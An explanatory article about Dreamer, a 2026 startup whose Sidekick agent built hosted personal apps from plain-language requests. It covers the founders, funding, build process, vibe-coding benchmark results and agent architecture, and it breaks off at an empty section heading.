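# Dreamer's personal agent builder: the 2026 beta, before its team joined Meta

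## What was Dreamer, and who built it?

Dreamer was an online service on which people made software by describing it in ordinary language. *Dreaming up personal agents*, published in the newsletter Ben's Bites when the service opened, gives the example of a recipe manager that writes shopping lists and orders groceries from Instacart. Dreamer's central agent, Sidekick, wrote the program and the company hosted it, so users got a working app on a phone or laptop without having to look at the code. The startup behind Dreamer opened a beta, a test version for outside users, on 17 February 2026. Its whole team joined Meta on 23 March.

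The service depended on large language models, which are AI models trained on text. They can write prose and code and decide which software to call. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions. In an AI agent, the model also chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using other programs. The investment fund CapitalG drew a starker contrast in *Dreamer* (2024), which announced its stake in the company. It described most AI systems as copilots that helped a person work, and a true agent as an autopilot that took the person out of the task. Dreamer's founders used the word "agent" more loosely, for anything people built on the service. A typical Dreamer agent was a small hosted app with its own code, prompts, data and screen.

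By early 2026, many products offered vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI model, without reading the code. Dreamer also supplied what a finished program needs to run. Chief executive Singleton said in *Dreamer*, Latent Space's March 2026 podcast interview, that users did not have to sign up with a database company or get access keys from a model provider. Dreamer could also run longer jobs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that keeps one program or user isolated from others.

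### The founders and /dev/agents

David Singleton, Hugo Barra, Nicholas Jitkoff and Ficus Kirkpatrick started the company in late 2024 under the name /dev/agents. Singleton had just left the payments company Stripe, which had once called itself /dev/payments. On Unix-like computers, /dev is the folder through which programs access hardware devices. On his blog, *flurries of latent creativity*, Singleton described the name as a homage to Stripe and a placeholder until the founders thought of a real one.

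Singleton was Stripe's chief technology officer from 2018 to 2024. Before that he was a vice president of engineering at Google, where he founded Android Wear, the version of Android for watches. He traced the new company to his last years at Stripe, which he told Latent Space had put some of the world's first AI agents into production. The first of those agents convinced him that the technology would change how everyone works with computers, but that ordinary people would find it hard to approach. Dreamer was his first job as a chief executive.

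Barra, who became chief product officer, led product management for Android at Google and then helped build the phone maker Xiaomi's business outside China. He later ran the Oculus virtual-reality products at Meta and co-founded Detect, a health diagnostics company. Jitkoff was the designer. The Org's directory entry *Nicholas Jitkoff* lists him at Google from 2006 to 2017 and then at Dropbox, Meta and Figma in turn. At Google he was principal designer on Material Design, the common visual style of the company's products.

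Barra and Singleton met at Google 18 years before the launch, when both were making mobile apps and no Android phone was yet on sale, according to The Neuron's newsletter report *Dreamer lets anyone build AI agents*. They met Jitkoff there in the same period. Singleton compared agents to the phones of that time. He said phones had needed somebody to solve shared technical problems before they worked for most people, and then needed outside developers, who produced far more through Google's Play Store than Google could have produced alone. He wanted Dreamer to solve the shared problems for agents and to bring in outside developers.

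Accounts from 2026 usually name only these three as founders, but the early reports are right to include Kirkpatrick. Singleton's LinkedIn post, quoted in MediaPost's *Alphabet, VC Lead Startup Investment Designing AI Agent To Work With Humans*, lists Kirkpatrick as a co-founder alongside Barra and Jitkoff, and The Verge's *Former Android leaders are building an ‘operating system for AI agents’* identifies him as chief technology officer. By the launch, his name no longer appeared. Singleton wrote that he had started the company "with Hugo, Nicholas and others", and Ben counted Singleton, Barra, Jitkoff and 14 more. Kirkpatrick may have left or may have been one of the "others"; neither Singleton nor Ben explained the omission.

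The omission is a little odd given how people introduced the company. Ben wrote that Singleton and Barra "built Android together", which gives them too much credit. Kirkpatrick was the founder who had worked on Android before Google bought it, and he later led the engineering of Google Play. He also helped create the Danger Hiptop, an early internet phone that T-Mobile sold as the Sidekick.

### The money

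/dev/agents raised $56 million in November 2024 in a seed round, the first large investment a startup takes from outsiders. The round was very big for a company with nothing on the market. CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, led it jointly with Index Ventures. CapitalG and another investor, Activant Capital, in its */dev/agents*, both give the same figure, as did press reports on the day, including SiliconANGLE's *New startup named /dev/agents led by Ex-Google, Meta tech leaders raises $56M* (2024). Some launch coverage, including Ben's, gives $50 million, which looks like rounding.

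Several of the individual backers had built platforms or AI companies. They included Android co-founder Andy Rubin, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

The evidence for the $500 million valuation is much weaker. Bloomberg reported it from one unnamed person who knew the deal. MediaPost and Mobile World Live repeated it with that attribution, so their reports add no confirmation, and CapitalG's announcement doesn't include a valuation. If the number is right, the investors got roughly a tenth of the company for their $56 million. It is best read as a plausible report of the valuation investors agreed to in 2024, which doesn't show what Dreamer was worth when it launched.

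### Software that people could shape for themselves

The problem the founders wanted to solve changed between the funding and the launch. In 2024 they were focused on developers. Singleton complained that "as a developer, it's just too hard to build anything good" with agents, and told SiliconANGLE that anyone could make an AI demo in hours but hardly anyone could make something that consumers would trust with a credit card. CapitalG likewise described an operating system that would equip developers, with consumers benefiting as customers for what those developers made.

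By 2026 consumers had become the builders. Singleton often gave the example of his sister, who is clever but has no technical background, and who has many problems that good software could solve. Even new coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code gave her no way to start. He said he kept meeting users who had years of ideas and had lacked only an engineer to build them. They had to use whatever software companies chose to sell, and companies rarely write a program for one family or one weekend.

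Ben's own experience supports this, and he had no stake in the company. He describes himself as non-technical, yet he had a personal agent reading his email and managing his projects from a small computer at home. He built it by typing instructions to a coding agent in a terminal, the text-only window that programmers use. It worked, and writing the code no longer held him up, but he spent a lot of time keeping servers running and finding out why things had crashed.

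Singleton did not present the ambition as new. He placed Dreamer in a line that runs through Smalltalk, HyperCard, Visual Basic and Yahoo Pipes, all of which tried to let more people make or alter software:

- Smalltalk came out of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s. It was a programming language and a working environment in one, and users could open up and change almost any part of the system while it ran. Its designers tried it out with children.
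- HyperCard, which Apple released in 1987, let people build "stacks" of linked cards with text, pictures and buttons. A scripting language close to English told the buttons what to do.
- With Visual Basic, from 1991, Microsoft let people draw a program's windows on the screen and attach code to each part.
- Yahoo Pipes, from 2007, worked on web data. Users joined boxes with lines to fetch, filter and combine feeds from different sites, until Yahoo closed the service in 2015.

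All four won devoted users, but none made programming an everyday skill, partly because they made the work easier without removing it. HyperCard users still had to write a script when the built-in buttons were not enough, and Pipes users had to know what a feed was and think in terms of data passing through filters. Singleton's users described the same problem when they said they needed an engineer.

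Barra stressed a different cause: programs had stopped working together. He cited Unix pipes, a feature from the early 1970s that feeds the output of one small program into another, so that users can assemble tools nobody planned. According to The Neuron's report of his account, desktop and web applications then separated everything again. On this view, a home-made program would remain a toy, however easy it was to write, because it could not reach the user's calendar, messages or other apps. Singleton made the same complaint about vibe coding. He said small apps made that way could not work together and would take the user's data freely. His answer was to build the shared foundations as well as the tool for making apps.

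In Singleton's view, language models had become better at writing software. In a June 2025 blog post, "Coding agents have crossed a chasm", he wrote that within a few months they had gone from a neat curiosity to something he could not imagine working without. A model could now make a change, look at the result and correct its own mistakes, which made it possible for people to describe what they wanted and leave the logic to the model.

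Singleton wrote that post more than six months after raising money for a developers' platform, and a few months before the first outsiders tried Dreamer. The founders therefore committed to the idea before coding agents were, by Singleton's own account, good enough to support it. Improvements in those agents probably let them shift their audience from developers to everyone, although the founders gave another reason for the change. They said they had expected a normal marketplace, in which developers build apps and consumers use them, but found that almost every user ended up building.

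### Alpha, beta and waitlist

That finding came from a closed alpha, a trial for invited users. Ben reported that the alpha had lasted four months by the time of the launch, so it must have begun around October 2025, about a year after the company started. Ben also reported "strong engagement" but gave no figures. So many early users wanted to do things with sport and cooking that the company added live sports data and a source of recipes.

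The company had about 17 people when the beta opened, according to both Singleton and Ben. Singleton said a core of about six had built the product. Everyone except Singleton worked as an individual contributor, though many had been managers elsewhere, and they relied heavily on coding agents. Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Dreamer used, supported the launch. Ben described a partnership, and Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who was by then running Anthropic Labs, interviewed Barra and Singleton about the product.

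Anyone could apply to join the beta, but applicants were put on a waitlist. Singleton said in the interview, which Latent Space released on 20 March, that the list was "quite long right now". Ben called the release a "public beta" and The Neuron called it an "open beta", which could have led readers to expect immediate access.

When someone signed up, one of Dreamer's own agents researched them, and the team gave priority to people who seemed likely to build things and report back, even if they were not very technical. For a limited time, listeners to the podcast could skip the queue through a special link.

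This makes the claim that almost every user built agents harder to interpret. The company had picked the alpha users, and it openly favoured builders in the beta. We would expect a high rate of building among such users, so it is little evidence of how many people in the general public, such as Singleton's sister, would have wanted to make software once they could.

People without an account could use some apps that others had made. For a ski trip to Big Sky in Montana, Singleton built an app that showed which lifts were running and tracked who had paid for what. He texted his friends a link, and they opened the app on their phones before any of them had joined Dreamer.

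## How did a request in plain language become a working agent?

Singleton made the ski-trip app by telling Sidekick what he wanted, and anyone on Dreamer could start the same way. Users opened Agent Studio, the service's building and editing area, on a computer or phone and described an idea. Sidekick then planned the work, tried out the data sources, wrote the code, ran it and fixed errors. Some minutes after describing the idea, users had an app to try. Almost all the evidence about these steps comes from the founders, and no independent test of Sidekick's builds seems to exist.

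### From a request to a plan

The first message did not have to be complete. The design agency Aerolab, which worked with the company on Dreamer's first apps, shows a sample conversation in *Designing what infinite possibilities look like*. The user asks for an app for trying on outfits, starting from their own photo. Sidekick replies "Let's go deeper", and the user adds that the app should first turn any snapshot into a studio-style picture with good lighting and a white background. The source is a portfolio page, so Aerolab may well have tidied up the exchange.

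Singleton told Latent Space that before writing code, Sidekick looked at the agents the user already had and at the available tools. Dreamer used "tool" to mean a connection to outside data or actions, such as Gmail, live sports scores or image generation. Sidekick then worked out how to reach the user's goal with these agents and tools, and whether anything was missing.

Sidekick occasionally refused a job because no tool supplied the data it needed. It told the user that it needed another tool, and Singleton saw each refusal as an opportunity for an outside developer to write one. A refusal is frustrating, but it is better than made-up data. A coding model with no access to a school's timetable can still produce a convincing one full of invented lessons, and a user who doesn't read code may not notice for days.

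The founders also described two steps that came before the coding. Sidekick drew up a short specification, which Dreamer called a blueprint, and the user could revise it. Misunderstandings were quickest to fix at this stage, since changing a sentence takes seconds and rebuilding an app takes minutes. Sidekick also made trial calls to the tools to see what data came back, so the model could write code for the actual format instead of guessing. A ski tool, for example, might report a lift's status as the word "open", as a number or as a pair of opening hours, and code written for one of these will fail on the others.

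### Writing, running and correcting

Sidekick wrote the code and the interface in a separate virtual machine. It then ran the app and tested whether it met the user's goal. If something failed, Sidekick changed the code and tried again. As it worked, it translated the build's technical messages into plain English, in whatever personality the user had given it. When it finished, the user got a hosted app and could ask for changes in the same conversation.

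Singleton attributed much of the product's success to this loop. Language models, like programmers, rarely get a program right in one pass. A model that can't run its code has to predict how the code will behave. Running it reveals specific problems to fix, such as an error message or a blank screen.

Some evidence from outside Dreamer supports this. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same written descriptions of web apps and up to five hours to build each one. A separate AI agent then tested the finished apps by clicking through them in a browser. Models that opened their own apps in a browser more often during the build tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72, and allowing for the time each model took made no difference. GPT-5.2 made nearly three times as many browser calls per app as the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex, and scored 53.5%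 compared with 37.9%. Better models may be better at both testing and coding, so these figures don't prove that testing caused the higher scores, though the gap between two such similar models suggests that it did.

A model can only correct the faults it notices, though. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe a shop app that announces "Discount applied!" when the customer enters a code but leaves the total unchanged. They planted 30 faults in four AI-built apps and asked three leading models to find them by examining the code. The best model, using the best prompt they tried, found 26. Sidekick also ran the apps it wrote, which should have helped, but it could still miss a fault like the discount error when the screen looked right.

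### TypeScript and the command-line kit

By default, Sidekick wrote in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, the language of web browsers. TypeScript code specifies the type of each piece of data, such as a number or a date, and a program called a compiler checks these types before the app runs. If one part of an app passes a start time as text to another part that expects a date, the compiler reports the exact line. In Python, which Singleton prefers when he codes by hand, the mistake would normally stay hidden until that line ran.

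An early, precise error message lets a coding agent correct its code sooner. Singleton's second reason for using TypeScript was that models had seen a great deal of it in training. The company first wrote its own software in Python but ended up with most of it in TypeScript, with types covering everything from the database to the screen. If an engineer or an agent renamed something in the database, the compiler could identify every screen that still used the old name. These checks don't catch a misunderstood request, so an app can pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

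Sidekick was built on a software development kit (SDK), a set of ready-made code and utilities for building on Dreamer. Engineers used the kit by typing commands in a command-line interface. The team built the kit first, and people could use it to write a Dreamer agent by hand, without Sidekick. Sidekick used the same commands when it wrote code.

That was a sensible choice for a team of about six, which had only one kit to maintain. Language models work in text, so typed commands suit them better than menus do. Singleton said that giving an agent enough context meant writing excellent documentation and making sure the commands could do everything a builder might need, which is also what human engineers want. A command that confused Sidekick would probably have confused people too.

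The shared kit also let users download an agent's code to their own computer, edit it there with a coding tool such as Cursor or Claude Code, and still reach the rest of Dreamer through the commands. They could not replace the coding agent inside Sidekick with one of those tools. Singleton said the people he was building for were not asking for that.

Swyx, the podcast's host, was impressed by the code export. He said that other AI app builders restrict what code can run so that their systems can handle it, while Dreamer gave each project a virtual machine that ran whatever the builder wrote. But a downloaded agent might still depend on Dreamer for its tools, database and access to language models, and Singleton did not claim that it would run anywhere else.

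### Inside the editor

In Agent Studio, the conversation with Sidekick ran down the left of the window, and users could preview the app as it took shape. A drawer at the bottom held the technical material, and most people could leave it shut. It contained:

- the full build log and the generated files, with a place to upload the user's own, such as a logo;
- the prompts, meaning the written instructions that the finished app sent to a language model while it was running;
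- a record of each time the app had done something, what had set it off and which model calls it had made;
- the app's separate functions, which a builder could run one at a time to see what happened.

The prompts were the most useful part for people who couldn't program. They were paragraphs of English that guided many of an agent's decisions, and users could rewrite them without asking Sidekick. Someone who wanted a travel-planning agent to stop suggesting early flights might only have to add a sentence. Dreamer put a sample prompt in each project to show the format.

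The editor also listed every saved version of an agent. Dreamer used its own system for this instead of Git, which nearly all programmers use. Singleton said Dreamer's system was more efficient and analysed what each version contained, but he conceded that the team might choose Git if it started again. In the earliest days the team had wanted something that Sidekick could handle easily, and it had kept the system since.

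### Singleton's conference planner

The fullest example of a build is the app Singleton demonstrated to Latent Space. He had made it the morning before for the AI Engineer conference, which Swyx runs. Big conferences usually pay an agency for an app that people use for two or three days, and neither he nor Swyx could think of more than one good conference app.

In his first prompt, Singleton named the agent AI Engineer Schedule Planner, asked for a custom schedule planner for the conference, and told Sidekick where to find the data. Sidekick produced a simple working version from that prompt alone. Singleton then asked for changes, including using a logo he uploaded as the title. He estimated that he spent 25 minutes on the app in total, between meetings, over a couple of hours.

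The finished app let Singleton search for a speaker, see who shared the stage and add the session to his schedule. Unlike most conference apps, it also had a button called "Guide me". Sidekick had sorted the programme into themes, and he picked agents, code generation, and a third that covered reasoning and reinforcement learning. He then pressed "build my schedule".

The app went through the conference one time slot at a time, making a separate call to a language model for each. The model chose the session that best matched the themes Singleton had picked and the information Sidekick had saved about him. The app filled the whole schedule in 30 to 40 seconds, then displayed it as a calendar. The activity record listed every call with its exact prompt and showed that Sidekick had selected Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast Anthropic model, for the job. Singleton could edit the prompt to change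 how the app chose sessions.

A design with one call per slot is easy to understand and debug. It also makes double bookings unlikely, because each call picks one session from those on at the same time. But unless each call also received the earlier choices, the app could pick good sessions that repeated each other, such as three introductions to the same subject. Singleton didn't say whether the calls included those choices.

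The conditions of the demonstration favoured Dreamer. Singleton is a very experienced engineer who had helped run conference apps, so he knew what to ask for. Swyx had already published the programme in two forms that software can read easily, a plain-text guide for language models and a structured list of sessions. A parent planning a school fair from a photographed leaflet would have much less to work with. The data also came from the previous year's conference, so nobody was going to follow the schedule and find out whether the choices were any good.

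### How long a build took

Singleton said that a first build often took 10 to 15 minutes and that smaller changes afterwards were much faster. At the launch a month earlier, Ben had reported 6 to 10 minutes "for moderate complexity." Both figures are rough impressions, and they don't necessarily conflict. Singleton may have had more ambitious apps in mind, and Ben did not say whether he had timed any builds or was counting only the first version. If Singleton's range held for his own planner, the first version took about half of his 25 minutes and the changes took the rest.

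Singleton admitted that some other services were faster, which he attributed to Sidekick's planning and testing. In tests by Tran and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 21 minutes to build an app, and GPT-5.3-Codex took 76. Those models had to set up a database and other services that Dreamer provided ready-made, so 10 to 15 minutes is believable for Dreamer.

Polished apps took far longer. Aerolab got from an idea to a working prototype in two or three days, but needed three months for seven apps. Its designers and developers used Claude Code and the design tool Figma Make alongside Sidekick, on a platform that was changing every week. They found it harder to decide how an app should behave than to build its interface. Their first calendar-aware news briefing worked but "felt flat", because they had not yet decided what the app should treat as important, and when.

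### Extra rounds and generic design

Complex agents needed more rounds of correction, as with other tools of this kind. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026), participants found that AI tools usually got static charts and basic interactions right at the first attempt, but did badly when an app had complex interactions or several views that had to change together. They still preferred asking the AI to fix its bugs over fixing them by hand. On Dreamer, a reading list would therefore be a safer first project than a family calendar that also booked tickets.

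The other common disappointment was that apps looked generic. Singleton told Latent Space that he can tell from the look of a simple to-do list app which model built it. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), a study of beginners at a hackathon, found that all their vibe-coded web apps had very similar interfaces. Dreamer's team tried to avoid this by building its own taste into the templates and prompts Sidekick used, and Singleton thought the results no longer felt especially generic.

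He was judging his own product, and its best-looking apps are poor evidence of what it usually produced. Barra had asked Aerolab for apps that would set the standard for everyone else, as Mario had on the Super Nintendo, and professional designers worked on them for months. Those apps show what Dreamer could display, but a beginner's first build may have looked quite different.

### Did first builds work "most of the time"?

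Singleton said the first thing Sidekick made "will work most of the time", but he gave no figure and didn't define "work".

The closest outside comparison is Vibe Code Bench, which tested models from the months when Dreamer was open. Its app descriptions are short and non-technical, much like a careful first prompt. Tran and colleagues prepared between 6 and 23 tests for each app. In a typical test, the testing agent signs up, writes a post, comments on it and signs out. An app passed a test if at least 90% of the steps succeeded. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed.

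| Apps tested by Tran and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 apps | 61.8 | 57.6 | 29.5 |
| 12 apps for personal use | 76.9 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| 37 apps with no email or payments | 71.3 | 63.6 | 34.2 |
| 7 apps with both email and payments | 29.6 | 41.6 | 13.5 |

The apps varied widely around these averages. Among the five best models, 12.8% of apps failed every test and only 8.8% passed every one. Nearly nine in ten apps therefore worked in the loose sense that they opened and did at least part of their job, but only about one in eleven did everything the user asked for. Singleton's claim is easy to believe if "works" has the loose meaning. For it to be true under the stricter one, Dreamer would have to have done far better than leading models did on their own.

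It probably did somewhat better. Among failures in apps that had started successfully, 20.4% were problems with sign-in or user roles, and 14.8% came from rules that wrongly blocked the user, often database rules about who may see which records. Dreamer handled sign-in and data ownership, so Sidekick had fewer chances to get them wrong. Dreamer's ready-made tools should also have reduced the steep drop seen in the benchmark when apps had to send email and take payments. But the largest group of failures, 46.7%, were features the model had left out, which hosting does not prevent. The blueprint might have helped there, if users read it closely.

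The result also depended partly on luck. Tran and colleagues had three models build the same six apps five times each, and the scores varied far more between builds than between repeated gradings of the same build. Someone who typed Singleton's first prompt again might have got a better or worse planner.

The models Dreamer's users had in early 2026 were much weaker than today's. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) with 83.5%. Since a grading change in November, an app has to complete every step to pass a test. Vals AI reports that this lowered scores across the board, so the real improvement since March is larger than the difference between the two headline scores. No model yet consistently produces apps that pass every test.

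*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 coding systems detailed designs for 18 apps and checked whether each button or field was present and whether it worked. The best system scored 0.553 out of 1 on web apps and 0.378 on Android apps. On the web, 13 of the 14 systems were better at including components than at making them work, and 90.1% of the web apps examined had controls that did nothing. The designs specified thousands of components, far more than a home-made recipe manager needs. But Dreamer's users judged an app by its screen, so they could have missed similar faults.

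Later edits bring a different risk, because they can break features that already work. Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial service for building apps by chat, each make a scheduler for workshop speakers, similar to Singleton's planner, and then change it in stages. At first, a speaker could take only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the original rule without any sign of an error. In Lovable's version, the list of speakers also vanished when the user reloaded the page. The researchers had asked for plain JavaScript, but TypeScript would not have prevented the loss of the rule, because code that lets a speaker take two slots is valid. They were looking for failures and found 23 across four apps, which doesn't show how often such failures happen. The results do suggest that Dreamer users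 needed to recheck old features after each change, which few people would think to do.

Benchmarks leave out the person who notices a fault and asks for a repair. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) collected 132 descriptions of vibe coding from blogs and other informal sources. Of these, 64% described quick success, 13% a struggle to find the right prompt, and 11% a breakdown or an abandoned project. That fits "most of the time" fairly well. However, people are more likely to write about successes than failures, and few go back to report that an app broke later. The survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) had less positive results. Non-developers, novices and professionals all agreed that they often had to prompt again and that AI-written code could look correct but behave incorrectly.

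The person most like Singleton's sister in this research is a professor of primary school studies described in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), which she co-wrote. She is skilled with software but is not a programmer. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and got the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with an app she could use. Her experience supports the idea that a determined beginner can build a usable app this way, though she did much of the work that Dreamer hoped to take over.

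Skill still seems to matter even when users write no code. The main finding of *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) is in its title. The study also notes that vibe coding suits apps with a visible interface, because users can easily judge a result that would have taken them a long time to make. This applies to Dreamer's planners and trackers, but less to agents that worked in the background, because the user might never see an email that an agent had missed. The keen builders Dreamer let in first were probably also better than average at asking for what they wanted.

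## What was a Dreamer agent made of, and how did agents work together?

On Dreamer, a trigger could start an agent without anyone opening it. The trigger could be a set time, an incoming email or a webhook, which is a message that another online system sends when something happens there. Singleton's conference planner ran when he pressed a button, but many Dreamer agents ran mostly in the background.

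### The parts of an agent

The trigger started a small program with several other parts. The table shows how the parts might fit together in an invented agent that collects dates from a school's emails.

| Part | What it did | In the school-email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Started the agent | An email arrives from the school |
| Ordinary code | Followed fixed steps | Checks whether the message is a duplicate |
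| Prompts | Gave a language model its instructions | Ask the model to find any dates that parents need to know |
| Sub-agent | Worked out a longer job for itself | Finds out what the museum on the class trip charges |
| Interface | Displayed results and took instructions | A calendar page that works on a phone |
| Database | Kept records between runs | One row for each event |
| Files | Held pictures and documents | The school's logo |

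Simple agents could do without some of these. A tip calculator, for instance, needs no trigger and no language model.

An agent was faster and cheaper to run if ordinary code handled whatever it could first, because code runs in a fraction of a second for almost nothing, while every call to a language model takes time and money. Singleton told Latent Space that email triggers could use filters, including filters in which a language model judged whether a message matched. Suppose a parent gets 100 emails a day, three of them from the school. If a model judges every message, the agent makes about 3,000 calls a month. If code checks the sender's address first, the agent makes about 90 but misses any message the school sends from a new address.

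Code is also better than a model at jobs with one right answer. In Singleton's ski-trip app, the friends entered what they had paid for and pressed "split" at the end of the weekend to find out who owed what. If four people spend $800, each person's share is $200, and someone who has paid $260 should get $60 back. A few lines of code will get this right every time. Recommending a restaurant that suits all four is a better use of a model, because nobody can write down the rule in advance.

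Each agent got its own SQLite database, which Dreamer created when the agent needed one. SQLite is a small database system that many phone apps use. It doesn't keep track of separate users, so the company wrote its own software to record who owned each row. When several people used the same agent, each saw only their own data unless the builder had made it public. On the ski trip everyone needed to see the expenses, so Singleton told Sidekick to make them visible to the whole group. A builder who forgot to mention this would get an app that showed each friend only their own spending. People would notice that mistake quickly, and it does less harm than showing everyone data that should be private.

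Users could get an agent's results without opening it. The dashboard, Dreamer's home screen, showed widgets from the user's agents and a feed in which background agents reported what they had done. An agent could also publish a private podcast. Singleton scanned a QR code to add his daily briefing to Apple Podcasts and listened to it in the car. The team had started with live voice conversation but turned to podcasts, partly because a phone can download them in advance.

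The founders' first plan was more radical. In December 2024, Singleton told Semafor that agents should come to the user, who would no longer search through a grid of apps (Albergotti, 2024, *Mobile pioneers say they’ll make ‘agentic AI’ a reality with new platform*). Barra expected screens that changed to suit the person and the task. By 2026, Sidekick wrote an app's screens when it built the app, and users opened the app much as they would any other. Saved screens are less flexible, but users can learn where things are.

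### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Dreamer's tools supplied the data that an agent's code and prompts worked with. They also let agents act on other services, for example by sending an email through Gmail.

Each tool was a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, compares MCP to a USB port, because every device needed its own connector before USB. An MCP server lists the actions it offers, and an AI agent, acting as the client, reads the list and calls the actions it needs. Someone could therefore write a snow-report tool once, and any Dreamer agent could use it.

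The USB comparison explains how a model connects to a tool, but not how it knows to use the tool well. A model may be able to call a grocery service's "add to basket" action without knowing that it should first check which shops deliver to the user's address. Dreamer let toolmakers add this sort of advice as skills, which are written instructions for the model. Anthropic has a feature with the same name. *What Anthropic Learned Building AI Agents in 2025*, a DEV Community summary of a conference talk, describes Anthropic's skills as relying on "progressive disclosure", meaning that the model gets detailed instructions only when a job calls for them. When an agent has dozens of tools, a model that has to read all the instructions before every job is slower and more easily distracted.

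Some tools were built in and had grey icons in the gallery. They covered general jobs such as understanding and generating images, turning text into speech, reading news feeds, translating and finding recipes. Dreamer promised to keep their interfaces stable, so an agent could keep making the same request in the same format even if the company replaced the model or service that handled it. Singleton gave the example of translation, which some users relied on to put Chinese podcasts into English. The best translation model might change within a year, and Dreamer would switch to the new one without anybody having to rebuild an agent.

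Results can change even when the interface stays the same. A new translation model might write longer sentences or treat names differently, and an agent that cut each summary to fit a small widget could then lose the end of it. For most home-made apps, this is a smaller risk than having the app stop working because a supplier has retired an old model, when the app's owner can't read the code to fix it.

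Branded tools gave access to a particular company's service. Someone who bought groceries from Instacart wanted the order to go there, even if Dreamer could find a cheaper shop. The branded tool let the user make that choice, but it also tied the agent to Instacart's prices, coverage and technical changes.

Outside developers could write tools too, and Dreamer reviewed the tools before publication. One outside developer built Ski Bum, which supplied the lift and snow data in Singleton's ski-trip app. Dreamer's own team connected directly to live data feeds for Formula 1, baseball and American football. Singleton stressed that this data was not scraped from web pages. That matters for an agent that runs unattended, because a scraper can fail when a website changes its layout, or keep running and collect the wrong numbers.

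### Who chose the model?

Dreamer also chose language models for its users. Singleton said users did not have to decide between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then two of the leading models, because the company kept testing models and Sidekick picked one for each job. Sidekick's choice of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 for the conference planner was reasonable, because a larger model would have added cost and delay to every time slot, probably for little improvement.

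The company never intended to train its own large model. Singleton told Albergotti that anyone starting such a business 18 months or two years earlier would probably have decided they needed one, but that the big labs' models had since become good enough. He also expected Dreamer to improve whenever those models did. Swyx calls companies like this "agent labs", which test other companies' models and send each job to the most suitable one.

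Swyx saw a weakness in Dreamer's use of separate tools for tasks such as understanding images and transcribing speech, because the newest models increasingly combined these abilities. An app that transcribes a recording and then asks a model about the text loses the speaker's tone of voice, which a model that accepts sound directly could use. Swyx thought separate tools would be fine 99% of the time. Singleton answered that Dreamer's agents could also start sub-agents that changed how they worked according to the data, which he expected would help the company keep up.

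### Anthropic's kit and Sidekick tasks

Dreamer used Anthropic's Agent SDK for these sub-agents, according to The Neuron. This kit, which is separate from Dreamer's own development kit, packages the machinery of Claude Code so that other companies can put it in their products. According to AI Engineer, the organisation behind Swyx's conference, it supplies the loop in which a model acts and looks at the result, access to files, tools, a way to isolate the agent, and basic support for saving and monitoring sessions. A company that uses it still has to run the agents somewhere, give them credentials for other services, and handle large numbers of customers.

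Dreamer did that remaining work for its users. An experienced engineer could have used Anthropic's kit to reproduce a good part of what Dreamer's sub-agents did, but a parent with an idea for a school-email agent would have got little from the kit alone. The kit also made Dreamer more dependent on Anthropic. Dreamer could send a single call, like those in the conference planner, to whichever company's model did best. But its longer jobs ran on the kit, which Anthropic had designed around Claude, so they probably used Claude models.

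Dreamer called these longer jobs Sidekick tasks, because they ran in Sidekick's context and with its knowledge of the user. Any Dreamer agent could start one. Each task had its own virtual machine and could use any tool on the platform and public information on the web.

A Sidekick task was useful when nobody could list the steps beforehand, such as when researching a stranger from a name and an email address. The first search may turn up a company page, an old blog or three people with the same name, and the next step depends on the result. The conference planner didn't need a Sidekick task for its schedule because it repeated the same steps for every time slot. Singleton said researching people was a very common use of Sidekick tasks, and Dreamer used them to research people on its own waitlist. The platform had no tool for ZoomInfo, a commercial database of business contacts, so the tasks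 often relied on the public web.

To-do lists that completed themselves were another popular use. The agent started a Sidekick task for each new item. Some tasks finished the whole job, often by calling another agent, while others did some research and helped the user take the first step. This flexibility made tasks slower and less predictable, because each one might make dozens of model calls and take a different route on each run.

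Barra was particularly struck that sub-agents could be written while an app was running. This meant an app could get help with a problem its builder had not foreseen. Ben described temporary agents that Sidekick created for specific jobs, and nothing in Singleton's account suggests that they altered the saved code of the app that had asked for them. The Neuron's description, "software that rewrites itself at runtime", therefore slightly overstates what happened.

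### The operating-system comparison

The founders described Dreamer as an operating system, the kind of software that runs a computer and lets its programs share the machine. They matched the parts as follows:

- Dreamer's website was the interface, like the desktop on a Mac or the home screen on a phone.
- Agents were the applications.
- Tools were the device drivers. A driver lets any program use a printer without knowing how that model of printer works, and a Dreamer tool did the same for Gmail or a ski resort's data.
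- Sidekick was the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs can't read a disk or use the network by themselves. They have to ask the kernel, which can refuse.

All of this ran on Dreamer's servers and worked with whatever operating system the user's phone or laptop already had. In 2024, Singleton compared the plan to the web browser, which had given developers one place to put an application that would work on every kind of computer.

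The comparison helps explain why the company built the shared foundations as well as the app builder, but it fits Sidekick less well than the other parts. Sidekick talked to the user and wrote programs, which a kernel doesn't do. When it combined several agents to meet a request, it was closer to a Unix shell, where users type commands and connect one program to another. A kernel also applies fixed rules, whereas Sidekick used a language model to interpret requests from people and agents, and this difference matters a great deal for security. The founders' phrase is most useful for describing Sidekick's position, because other agents had to go through it.

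### Functions and the grocery example

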